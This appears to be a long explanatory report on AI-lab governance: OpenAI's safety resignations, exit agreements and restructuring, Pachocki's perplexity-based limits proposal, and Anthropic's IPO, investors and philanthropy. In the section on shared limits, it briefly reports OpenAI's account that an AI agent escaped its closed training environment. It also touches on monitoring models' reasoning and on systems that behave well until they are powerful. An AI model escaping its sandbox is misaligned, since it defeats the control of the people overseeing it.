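Sutskever resigned on 14 May. He had voted to dismiss Altman, but in a friendly parting message he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Leike resigned at the same time and gave his reasons three days later.

Leike had been optimistic about OpenAI's approach to alignment, and in December 2022 he published an essay explaining why. When he left, he wrote that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world to do this research. But he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities "for quite some time", he wrote, and they had reached a breaking point. He said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a phrase that Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) and many others repeated. He still hoped the colleagues he left behind could change the company, and told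 them, "I am counting on you" (Goldman, 2024). He joined Anthropic within two weeks.

His resignation carried weight because it was hard to attribute to ignorance or dislike of the company. OpenAI had chosen him to lead the work and had cited that work as proof of its seriousness. He had professional reasons to want more chips, as most research managers do, and he soon joined a competitor, but neither fact explains why OpenAI would promise the chips and then withhold them.

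Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had much more to do. He and Greg Brockman then published a longer answer, which Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* found long-winded and vague. They wrote that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI and that practical experience could help guide the work, but they did not mention the 20%.

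More safety researchers left over the summer. Fortune (2024) named eight of them in August, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, estimated that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI and that only about 16 remained. This is one former employee's estimate, and people leave fast-growing companies for many reasons. The best evidence that not every departure was a protest comes from Schulman, who also went to Anthropic. He said that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research and that he was not leaving for lack of support.

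### The exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested equity. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which "vests" once an employee has worked long enough to earn it. At most companies, former employees keep their vested equity whatever they say about the company.

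Kokotajlo had refused, expecting to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. He joined OpenAI in 2022 hoping it would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI, and left because he had lost confidence that it would.

Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that he had not known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. The signature does not prove that he knew, since he may have signed without reading closely, but it made his denial much harder to believe, particularly for people who had recently seen the board dismiss him for lack of candour. Before the end of the month, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from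 their promise not to criticise the company.

After the affair in May 2024, outsiders could no longer treat former staff's earlier silence as even mild evidence that little had been wrong at OpenAI. The affair also weakened the case for placing safety-minded people inside labs, which relied partly on their being free to leave and raise the alarm. 80,000 Hours had recommended many kinds of work at leading labs in 2023, but by July 2024 it had cut its OpenAI listings to safety and security jobs.

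### What former employees wrote

Once they could speak, some former employees joined current staff of AI companies in publishing an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on 4 June 2024. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI staff, and several stayed anonymous because they still worked there. The signatories asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators, to support open criticism, and not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was important, and already had an anonymous hotline.

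The letter mostly concerned the rights of staff. In August, Kokotajlo and another former researcher, William Saunders, went further in a letter about a California AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed. They wrote that they had joined OpenAI to help make its systems safe and resigned because they no longer trusted it to develop those systems safely, honestly and responsibly. OpenAI replied that the two men had misrepresented its position and that it wanted federal rather than state rules.

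By 2025 former employees were focusing on the company's structure. Twelve of them asked to support part of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, arguing that the non-profit's control was essential to its mission. Others signed Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to protect that control. To support its case, the letter quotes OpenAI's own leaders. Altman said in 2017 that OpenAI was a non-profit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders", and Brockman said that the true mission was for AGI to go well, whoever built it. OpenAI replied that its non-profit "isn't going anywhere" and that the mission would stay the same.

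### The change of structure

The non-profit could dismiss the chief executive, and it was due to receive all profits once investors had made a hundred times their money. In 2024 OpenAI planned to give it a minority stake in the company in exchange for its control and its claim to those profits. The non-profit would then probably have become an ordinary grantmaking foundation.

*Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with a non-profit law expert at UCLA, discusses what the non-profit would lose by giving up control of OpenAI. The host, Rob Wiblin, did not blame OpenAI for taking investors' money, since a lab that relied on donations would have fallen too far behind to matter. But he doubted that any payment could make up for losing control, because foundations struggle to spend even a few billion dollars well on AI safety, whereas a board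 that controls a leading lab can take part in its biggest decisions directly. Chan Loui agreed that this control was in a sense priceless, but thought the directors might reasonably conclude that they had already lost it in practice. The non-profit had reported about $19 million in assets for 2022, and the business below it was worth $157 billion by the time of the interview.

In May 2025, after talks with the two attorneys general, OpenAI said the non-profit would stay in control after all. The restructuring, completed on 28 October 2025, made the company a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Anthropic, and removed the cap on investors' profits. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors. It received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, and will be entitled to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. On safety and security,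 the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The payment looks far better than the $37.5 billion that people were discussing when Wiblin recorded the interview, but most of the difference comes from OpenAI's growth:

| | 2024 proposal, as reported | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the non-profit's stake | $37.5 billion | about $130 billion |
| Value of OpenAI | $157 billion | about $500 billion |
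| Stake as a share of the company | about 24% | 26% |
| Control over the company's directors | would have ended | kept |

Wiblin had heard that a fair price in 2024 might have been closer to $80 billion, or about half the company's value. So the critics won very little extra money for the non-profit, but almost everything they wanted on formal control. It is unclear whether that control would hold in a crisis, because the non-profit had the same power over Altman's job in November 2023 and could not enforce its decision to fire him.

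### Which complaints hold up?

The complaint about how OpenAI treated its staff has the best evidence. The exit agreements are in writing, and OpenAI admitted that the equity clause was wrong and changed its policy within days of the first report. The only remaining dispute is over what Altman knew.

The charge that OpenAI broke its promises is nearly as strong on computing power but weaker on the non-profit. Several people described the shortfall in computing power, the team's co-leader complained about it publicly, and Altman later gave a different account of what the 20% was for. OpenAI has published no figures that contradict the reported shortfall. On the non-profit, the company planned to give up what it had repeatedly described as its main safeguard, but under pressure it kept the most important part.

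Leike's charge that OpenAI put products before safety is harder to prove, because it depends on how fast a careful lab ought to move. According to Axios, OpenAI came to believe that the safest course was to release the technology widely and early, so that people could get used to it and find its flaws. That works well for faults that show up often and do limited damage, but it offers much less protection against a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do serious harm, which the Superalignment team was meant to study. OpenAI's failure to give that team enough chips is good evidence of its priorities in 2023 and 2024, but it does not show that any particular release was reckless.

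Someone who fears a catastrophe would nearly reverse this ranking, because an unfair contract harms a few hundred well-paid people, while developing superintelligence too quickly could harm everyone. The contracts still matter for safety, because a company that buys silence makes it hard for anyone to check how carefully it works.

### The proposal for shared limits

OpenAI's public position on pace had changed by the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told staff in September that the company might slow its most advanced work if rivals did the same. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, after an AI agent escaped its closed training environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost". The pause may have set OpenAI back less than it usually would,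 because the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan.

On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published figures that labs normally keep secret. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the figures showed how well its models predict text before any later training. The measure is an average over a test passage:

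log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token)

N is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the passage, and p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A lower score means better prediction. At 0.69, the model is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Pachocki expected major new abilities to appear at scores of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, and today's methods of checking models to work less well there. He proposed that labs agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they had reached a stated goal in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning.

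Altman and Brockman made the wider argument eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and called on every frontier lab to commit to the same. Under their proposal, limits on how far AI may exceed people could rise as safety methods improved, but a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They also considered it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, found it comical that the head of one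 of the largest labs was worried about the speed of AI.

### How safety researchers received it

Safety researchers were kinder, especially about the figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, collects early reactions. Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI and added, "More than Anthropic did!" Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, was "very glad" and hoped other companies would follow. Mowshowitz also thanked OpenAI and called on Anthropic to publish its own scores.

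They doubted that perplexity would work as a limit because it measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although training after pretraining made the models far more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress.

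Scores from different labs are also hard to compare. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) explained that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their average score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well and each has a total score of 90. The one that divides the passage into 100 tokens averages 0.90, and the one that divides it into 130 averages 0.69. A limit that didn't adjust for this would therefore stop Anthropic first. OpenAI employees answered that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. Davidmanheim thought a good-faith proposal would have included the adjustment without a rival having to ask for it.

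Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch was harsher still, replying that a lab could easily worsen its score while hardly harming the abilities it cared about. He also argued that research would keep advancing under any limit on finished models, so a lab could jump ahead as soon as the limit ended. He preferred caps on computing power.

Dina reports that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan raised some of the same objections in December. He added that limiting pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, and that this method may be riskier. Kaplan works for a competitor, but independent researchers had already made his first two points.

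The November essay on human control also drew qualified praise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, called it "excellent" for opposing a future run by AI. But in the same passage he wrote that refusing to hand over control is not a plan, and that it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build superintelligence without a good plan.

The community's view of OpenAI has softened in one respect, as some critics now credit the company with being more open than Anthropic about how fast its models are improving. In these reactions, no one withdrew the complaints of 2024, and praising a company for publishing data does not mean trusting it to restrain itself. Unlike the Superalignment pledge, which set a number without an agreed way to measure it, the new proposal includes a measure, though a disputed one, but does not yet set a number.

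## What do Anthropic's early safety investors say now?

Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who helped fund Anthropic's start in 2021, now say AI is moving too fast. Tallinn wants labs to stop training new models altogether. Moskovitz, who no longer owns his shares personally, wants Anthropic and its rivals to slow down. Both men object mainly to the race between labs, and neither seems to have said outright that he should never have invested in Anthropic.

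### How much the listing raised

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, above the $70 to $78 range it had suggested to investors, and the shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day.

Reports of the amount raised differ because they count different sales. The public offering of about 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026). Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, also agreed to buy $26 billion of shares at the same price in a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers outside the public offering, bringing the total to $107.3 billion. On 20 November Anthropic announced that its underwriters, the banks that ran the offering, had bought millions more shares. That brought the public offering to about $93.5 billion, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, and the combined total to almost $120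 billion.

Nearly all of this money went to the company. The seven co-founders each sold about 3.38 million shares for about $280 million, just under $2 billion in total.

Estimates of what Anthropic is worth vary even more. The last column of the table shows the company's value divided by the share price. The value for 19 November is a rough calculation that uses the same number of shares as the figure for 20 November.

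| Date in 2026 | Price per share | Value of Anthropic | Implied number of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| May (private funding round) | about $59 | $965 billion | 16 billion |
| 18 November (offer price) | $83 | about $1.5 trillion | 18 billion |
| 19 November (close) | about $97 | about $1.3 trillion | 13 billion |
| 20 November (afternoon) | $85 | about $1.1 trillion | 13 billion |

The $1.5 trillion is a "fully diluted" value, which includes shares that a company has promised but not yet issued, such as those it owes to staff. The $1.1 trillion appears to leave them out. With those shares included, Anthropic was still worth about $1.5 trillion at $85 a share, so it had not lost $400 billion in two days.

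Before the sale, large investors placed orders worth about $400 billion, roughly five times the value of the shares on offer. Tallinn had originally hoped to buy shares so that people indifferent to safety could not. A handful of rich people could do that in 2021, when the whole Series A was $124 million, but nobody could when demand was $400 billion. According to Dina, Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on the exchange, on 21 December. Funds that track the index will then have to buy the shares, whatever their managers think about AI.

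Dario Amodei said before ringing the opening bell that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start. Critics expect the listing to test that commitment, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

### Tallinn wants training to stop

In 2023, two years after leading Anthropic's first funding round, Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed." He saw a "dissonance" between the labs' private worries and their public reluctance to act on them. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had just organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and he was disappointed that Anthropic and other labs he had funded did not sign it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had a policy of not signing petitions.

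In the same interview, Tallinn called Anthropic "way more safety conscious" than any other lab he had seen. He praised it for delaying the release of its chatbot, Claude, and for Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow written principles. But he thought the leading companies were advancing so quickly that even the conscientious ones could no longer keep AI from getting out of control. He said he was not sure that Anthropic, or anyone else, should be doing the work at all. He wanted governments to limit the computing power a developer may use to train a new model.

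His regret in 2023 was therefore more about the strategy than the choice of company. If Anthropic really was the most careful lab, he had picked well, and picking well had not helped enough. That is a more serious problem for the strategy than a bad choice, because an investor who backs the wrong lab can look for a better one.

By December 2026 Tallinn had gone beyond asking for a limit and was calling for a moratorium on training. He told the BBC that he expects "extinction in the next few years" if people do not keep AI under control, and that no government has understood what is about to happen. He wanted the moratorium because labs increasingly use AI to build better AI, and models could begin to improve themselves without human help. Meanwhile, people could keep using existing models while they prepared to take the next steps more carefully, as Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could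 threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) explains.

Tallinn's reported remarks were about governments and the industry as a whole, but one of his examples concerned Anthropic. He said the Trump administration had taken a step in the right direction when it stopped the public release of one of the company's most advanced models. His stake in Anthropic is reportedly worth about $18 billion, which would be about 1.6% of the company at its 20 November valuation.

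Tallinn's support for a moratorium is more likely sincere than self-serving. The BBC noted that some people dismiss the industry's calls for rules as a way for the biggest developers to protect their lead, while others see its dire predictions as advertising. His moratorium would give Anthropic some protection, because it would leave Claude on sale and prevent anyone from training a better rival. But investors value Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars largely because they expect it to keep growing, and a ban on training would probably make Tallinn's shares worth much less. He had also been worried about AI for more than a decade before Anthropic existed.

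### Moskovitz says he invested "to promote safety, not racing"

Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit in early 2025, well before the listing, so that they would not personally profit from selling them on the stock market, their spokesman told The New York Times. He declined to name the non-profit. Matrice Jacobine (2026) reposted the opening of the Times report on LessWrong under the title *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, put the stake at $500 million and described the new owner as a "nonprofit vehicle" that would reinvest the returns.

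The Times reported that the stake would now be worth billions. If it was worth $500 million around the time of the transfer, it is possible to work out a rough upper limit. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and it was worth about 24 times as much at the offer price:

$500 million × ($1.5 trillion ÷ $61.5 billion) ≈ $12 billion

The real figure must be lower, because Anthropic has since issued many new shares, which reduced the percentage that earlier investors own. Even so, the couple probably gave up several billion dollars of later gains.

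That makes Moskovitz's criticism easier to trust, since he can no longer get richer from Anthropic's success. But the non-profit is anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell who decides when to sell the shares or whether Moskovitz and Tuna still have any say.

On the day of the listing, Moskovitz told the Times, "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing." He said AI was moving too fast and that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". He had already posted several times on social media that Anthropic and AI in general were advancing too quickly for society to control.

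Moskovitz criticises Anthropic by name, although he criticises its competitors for the same thing. Tallinn had made a partial exception for Anthropic in 2023, but Moskovitz makes none in his statement. The Times described him as worried and unhappy, but in the statement he defends his reasons for investing and does not call the investment a mistake. According to the Times, he had earlier fallen out with OpenAI's leaders as the company became more of a business.

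A sceptic could answer that Moskovitz funded a plan that included racing, because a race to the top only works if Anthropic stays close to the front. In his defence, Anthropic was tiny in 2021, and Eric Schmidt also thought he was backing a research lab. Moskovitz could reasonably have failed to foresee a company worth a trillion dollars, but it is harder to see how he could have expected Anthropic to stay at the frontier without competing.

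Moskovitz and Anthropic's leaders also disagree less than his statement might suggest. In an essay published in September 2026, Amodei himself called for slower growth in the abilities of frontier models. Moskovitz's statement does not answer the difficult question of what Anthropic should do if its rivals refuse to slow down. Tallinn avoids that question by asking for a halt that would apply to everyone.

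### What can a minority shareholder still do?

As long as the co-founders agree with one another, they can outvote all other shareholders combined, so voting shares give an outside investor little more power than non-voting shares. In 2025, holders of Series A shares could still block one way of weakening the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They have probably lost that power, because preferred shares like theirs normally convert to ordinary shares when a company lists.

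On 14 October, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, wrote to Amodei asking Anthropic to pause its listing. Levine oversees public pension funds worth more than $325 billion, which have about $7 million in Anthropic through private equity funds. Anthropic had called for slower AI development and had warned in its draft listing documents that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence, so Levine thought it should be equally cautious about going public. This account comes from *Anthropic拿出3208亿，这是为AI灭世论“买单”吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

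Anthropic listed five weeks later and sold 980 million shares, more than the 825 million it first offered. The pension funds held less than 0.001% of the company, so any influence Levine had came from public office. Anthropic might have found it harder to refuse one of its first backers, but there seems to be no confirmed report that Moskovitz or Tallinn asked for a delay.

Moskovitz had a more direct way to be heard, because as a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board he could argue with the directors. He also has long-standing ties to people inside the company. Fortune (2025) reported that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna, had joined Anthropic by early 2025. This kind of private persuasion may work, but outsiders cannot see whether it does, and the same was true of Karnofsky's years on OpenAI's board.

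Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can also sue under Delaware law if they believe its directors have failed to strike the required balance between profit and the public good. They normally need to own 2% of the shares between them, but at a listed company shares worth $2 million are enough, so the listing made it much easier to qualify. If reports of his stake are right, Tallinn owns many times that amount. Winning would be difficult, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in it, unless no sensible person would have approved it. A judge would probably accept the need to keep up with rivals in order to influence them as a reason for going faster.

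Investors can at least find out whether Anthropic's safeguards work under pressure. Anthropic's listing documents show who can pause a model's release. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. A listed company has to publish its results, so outsiders will know when Anthropic has had a bad quarter and can watch what it releases next. They will find it harder to learn whether anyone proposed a pause and was overruled.

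Selling the shares would be the clearest protest, but it would hardly affect Anthropic. The buyer would pay the seller, and the company would keep the money it raised in 2021. Even a sale of $18 billion would be small beside the $400 billion of orders for the offering, so new owners would be easy to find. Most of them would probably care less about safety than Tallinn does. He would lose whatever influence he has as a shareholder but gain billions of dollars to spend on safety research or on campaigning for a moratorium. The intervention he praised in December came from a government, which did not need to own shares to stop the release.

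## Can organisations funded by Anthropic shares judge Anthropic?

Organisations funded by Anthropic shares can judge Anthropic, but some are freer to do so than others. Groups that rely on Dustin Moskovitz are funded by an early Anthropic investor who wants the company to slow down. A group that accepted money from Anthropic's public benefit fund would be judging the company that pays it. In late November 2026 most of the promised money had not reached any charity, so the amounts are only what the shares were worth on particular days.

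### Four streams of money

Anthropic announced the **public benefit fund** on 18 October 2026, a month before its listing. According to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Anthropic contributed 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, worth about $74 billion at the 23 November closing price of $87.64. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic's board controls it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of that board, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the listing documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

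The fund is also designed to grow faster than Anthropic. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the board may add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the offer price of $83, so the first addition could come at $124.50. At that price the fund's existing shares would be worth about $105 billion and the extra 2% about $45 billion, so a 50% rise in the share price could more than double the fund, from $70 billion to $150 billion.

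The seven **founders** have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Each holds about 240 million shares, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports, so the value at the offer price is easy to check:

7 × 240 million × 0.8 × $83 ≈ $112 billion

The founders' pledge was worth nearly $80 billion at the last private share price, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). Its paper value rose by more than $30 billion between the private funding round of May 2026 and the listing, although the founders had not promised any more shares. Anthropic's listing documents call the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided who will receive the money or when.

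About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation programme. The company matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. Staff took giving seriously early on. *Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026) mentions a former employee who was asked at interview whether he would give two-thirds of his equity to charity and was unsure whether the job depended on his answer. Some of the shares are in donor-advised funds, accounts at a charity from which the donor later recommends grants. These accounts have no annual payout requirement, so the money may take years to reach working charities.

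The **early investors** are the fourth source. Jaan Tallinn controls a stake reportedly worth $18 billion. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna gave their stake to a non-profit that their spokesman would not name. Polaris Ventures, the foundation that bought shares in both early rounds under its former name, may still hold some.

| Stream | Value and assumed share price | Who decides | When money could move |
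|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit fund | $74 billion at $87.64 | Anthropic's board | No timetable announced |
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion at $83 | The seven founders | Up to a year after the listing for most shares |
| Employees' gifts and company match | $76 billion at $95 | Individual employees | Spring 2027 for most shares |
| Early investors | Tallinn: reportedly $18 billion; Moskovitz and Tuna: less than $12 billion at $83 | Tallinn; an unnamed non-profit | Not public |

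TechCrunch's widely repeated estimate of $156 billion covers only the fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match. It uses a price of about $95, where the shares traded early on their first day:

$80 billion + $23 billion + $53 billion = $156 billion

Using the same method, Canelakes estimates $144 billion for 23 November and about $136 billion at the offer price. The fund's part is the most certain, because Anthropic has disclosed the number of shares. The $23 billion is TechCrunch's own estimate of what employees have pledged, and the match depends on it. A match of $53 billion on $23 billion is 2.3 shares for each share pledged, which implies that about two-thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the three-for-one rate. The estimate leaves out the early investors and the founders, whose pledge would add about $128 billion at $95 a share.

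### How much will reach AI safety?

Nobody has published a breakdown by cause. Anthropic's examples for the fund are large donations to traditional non-profits, payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The company says it keeps its own safety research in-house because that work also has commercial value. The fund could therefore spend tens of billions of dollars while giving little to outside safety groups.

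Employees' gifts are a more likely source. Before the listing, The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* predicted that AI listings would bring effective altruism a large amount of money. But effective altruists also give to global health and animal welfare, and charities in both fields are courting Anthropic's staff, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

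Even a small part of this money would transform the AI safety field. At $87.64 a share, the employees' pledges and the match come to about $70 billion. If a tenth of that went to AI safety over twenty years, the field would receive $350 million a year, or about $318,000 for each of the roughly 1,100 people estimated to have worked on AI safety full time in 2025. Existing groups would struggle to spend so much well. "Deploying philanthropic capital is hard", Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, told the Associated Press. New groups would probably form to use the money, and many would have no other large donor.

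Anthropic also pays for some advocacy directly. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic has promised not to use the public benefit fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, but the promise does not cover its other money.

### The charge of dependence

In a post on X on 14 September 2026, Kevin Bass (kevinnbass, 2026) called for a congressional investigation into what he named the "Anthropic Network". His main target was METR, which he said Dario Amodei had proposed as an outside evaluator of Anthropic's models.

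Bass argued that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, held more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock and provided most of the money for the groups around METR. He reasoned that many of METR's funders would fail if Anthropic did, so METR could not risk harming the company. "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll," he wrote. He added that the same money funded alarming journalism about AI through the Tarbell Center, and that the alarm created demand for evaluators and regulation.

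The accusation came when effective altruism was already a political target. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) describes sharp criticism of the movement from the Trump White House. A former White House official, Taylor Budowich, attacked Amodei over a 2010 blog post that compared how bad the deaths of adults and infants are. This context helps explain why an argument about foundation assets ended in a call for Congress to act, but it does not make Bass wrong about the money.

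The two halves of Bass's argument are also hard to reconcile. If safety groups mainly wanted to protect Anthropic's share price, they would be unlikely to pay for articles warning that its products might kill everyone, or to support rules that could delay its models. Bass answers that fear makes powerful AI look impressive and lets Anthropic shape the rules in its own favour. That is possible, but it lets him read either praise or alarm as serving the company, which makes his theory hard to test.

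His simpler and stronger point is that a few donors provide much of the safety field's money, and some of them became much richer because Anthropic succeeded. The New York Times report reposted by Matrice Jacobine calls Moskovitz the biggest funder of AI safety non-profits. GrantExec's grant database, *Good Ventures Foundation*, lists some organisations that rely on the couple's money. The 2024 entries include $17.9 million for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Helen Toner worked; $20.5 million in two grants to the RAND Corporation; and $11.8 million to the Horizon Institute for Public Service. All three work on AI policy. None of the nine grants at the top of the list, the smallest of which is $5.9 million, went to METR, though it could have received a smaller sum or money from another group that Good Ventures supports.

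The conflict of interest will worsen if Anthropic's founders and staff become major donors, because they would choose which critics of their own company to fund. It may affect behaviour before any money arrives, since a safety group that hopes for gifts in spring 2027 already has a reason to soften any criticism of Anthropic.

### Does Good Ventures hold $7 billion of Anthropic stock?

The claim is unconfirmed. The latest tax return summarised on ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* page lists total assets of $7.94 billion and covers the year to June 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna gave up their Anthropic shares in early 2025, so that return could not show the gift even if Good Ventures received it. The summary also does not list individual investments. The following year's return should show whether the foundation received the shares, because private foundations have to list their holdings.

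Bass may have calculated his figure rather than taken it from a disclosed holding. He wrote that the stake was worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about sixteen months later. Multiplying $500 million by the rise in Anthropic's valuation between March 2025 and May 2026 gives about $7.8 billion. Like the $12 billion ceiling for the offer price, that result does not account for newly issued shares, so the true value in May was probably lower.

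His claim that Anthropic makes up most of the portfolio is also doubtful. Adding $7.7 billion of shares to the foundation's June 2024 assets would put Anthropic at about 49% of the total. That is still a high concentration, and it could have passed half if the other assets shrank. Whether Good Ventures owns the shares at all matters far more to the charge of dependence than whether the figure is 45% or 55%.

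### What would a fall in the share price do to a funder?

Suppose Bass is right, and a foundation has $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares and $7.9 billion in other assets. Suppose it spends 5% of its assets each year, about the minimum the law requires of an American private foundation:

annual budget = 5% × (other assets + Anthropic shares)

| Fall in Anthropic's share price | Total assets | Annual budget | Cut in budget |
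|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15.6 billion | $780 million | None |
| 25% | $13.7 billion | $684 million | 12% |
| 50% | $11.8 billion | $588 million | 25% |
| 100% | $7.9 billion | $395 million | 49% |

Such falls can happen quickly. Anthropic shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed 21% lower, at $87.64, two trading days later. That would have cut this foundation's budget by about a tenth on paper.

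The last row counts against Bass's claim that organisations would fail if Anthropic did. If its Anthropic shares became worthless, Good Ventures could still spend $395 million a year, slightly more than the $377 million it paid out in the year to June 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna could also add more, as contributions to the foundation that year came to $801 million. The damage would be much worse if grantees had hired staff based on the larger budget, or if a general collapse in technology shares cut the value of the foundation's other assets too.

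The example also suggests that the funder's attitude puts more pressure on an evaluator than the share price does. If an evaluator receives $10 million a year from this foundation and publishes a finding that lowers Anthropic's share price by 10%, the foundation loses $770 million in assets. If the foundation then cuts every grant in proportion, the evaluator loses about $500,000 a year. An evaluator can survive that, and might lose more if it became known for being too lenient. The greater danger is that the foundation resents its own loss and stops funding the evaluator entirely.

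### The replies

One reply is that evaluators do not take money from the companies they test. METR has said in the past that it accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and computing credits. If it still follows that rule, Bass's remark about the payroll is factually wrong. But a ban on lab money does not cover donors who hold lab shares. Safety groups could extend their rules to these donors, at the risk of losing their largest supporters, or at least publish how much of their income these donors provide.

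Others rely on separating the people who own the shares from the people who choose the grants. Moskovitz and Tuna removed their personal interest when they gave up their shares. Good Ventures also takes its grant recommendations from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. A stronger firewall would have independent managers sell the shares on a fixed schedule and give grantmakers no say in the timing. Outsiders can't check whether the unnamed non-profit works this way.

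A firewall around shares would not deal with personal ties either. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, and Joe Carlsmith both work at Anthropic after years at Open Philanthropy. Their former colleagues may find it awkward to fund criticism of them, even if nobody's budget depends on the result.

Anthropic owns the public benefit fund outright, so the fund cannot use this defence in its present form. Even the directors the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects are responsible for the business as well as the fund. An outside panel could choose the fund's safety grants and commit the money for several years at a time. Anthropic has promised more details of how it will govern the fund, so it may yet adopt a similar arrangement.

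The best evidence of independence is that people funded this way criticise Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, covers METR's questions about the methods behind the company's risk reporting. METR raised them about a month after Bass said it could not risk harming Anthropic. 80,000 Hours, whose largest donor has long been Open Philanthropy, now tells readers that companies such as Anthropic are gambling with everyone's future. The Center for AI Safety, which has also received Open Philanthropy grants, helped publish a statement against the company just before its listing. Nate Soares, who heads MIRI, wrote *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, although both Open Philanthropy and Tallinn have given to MIRI.

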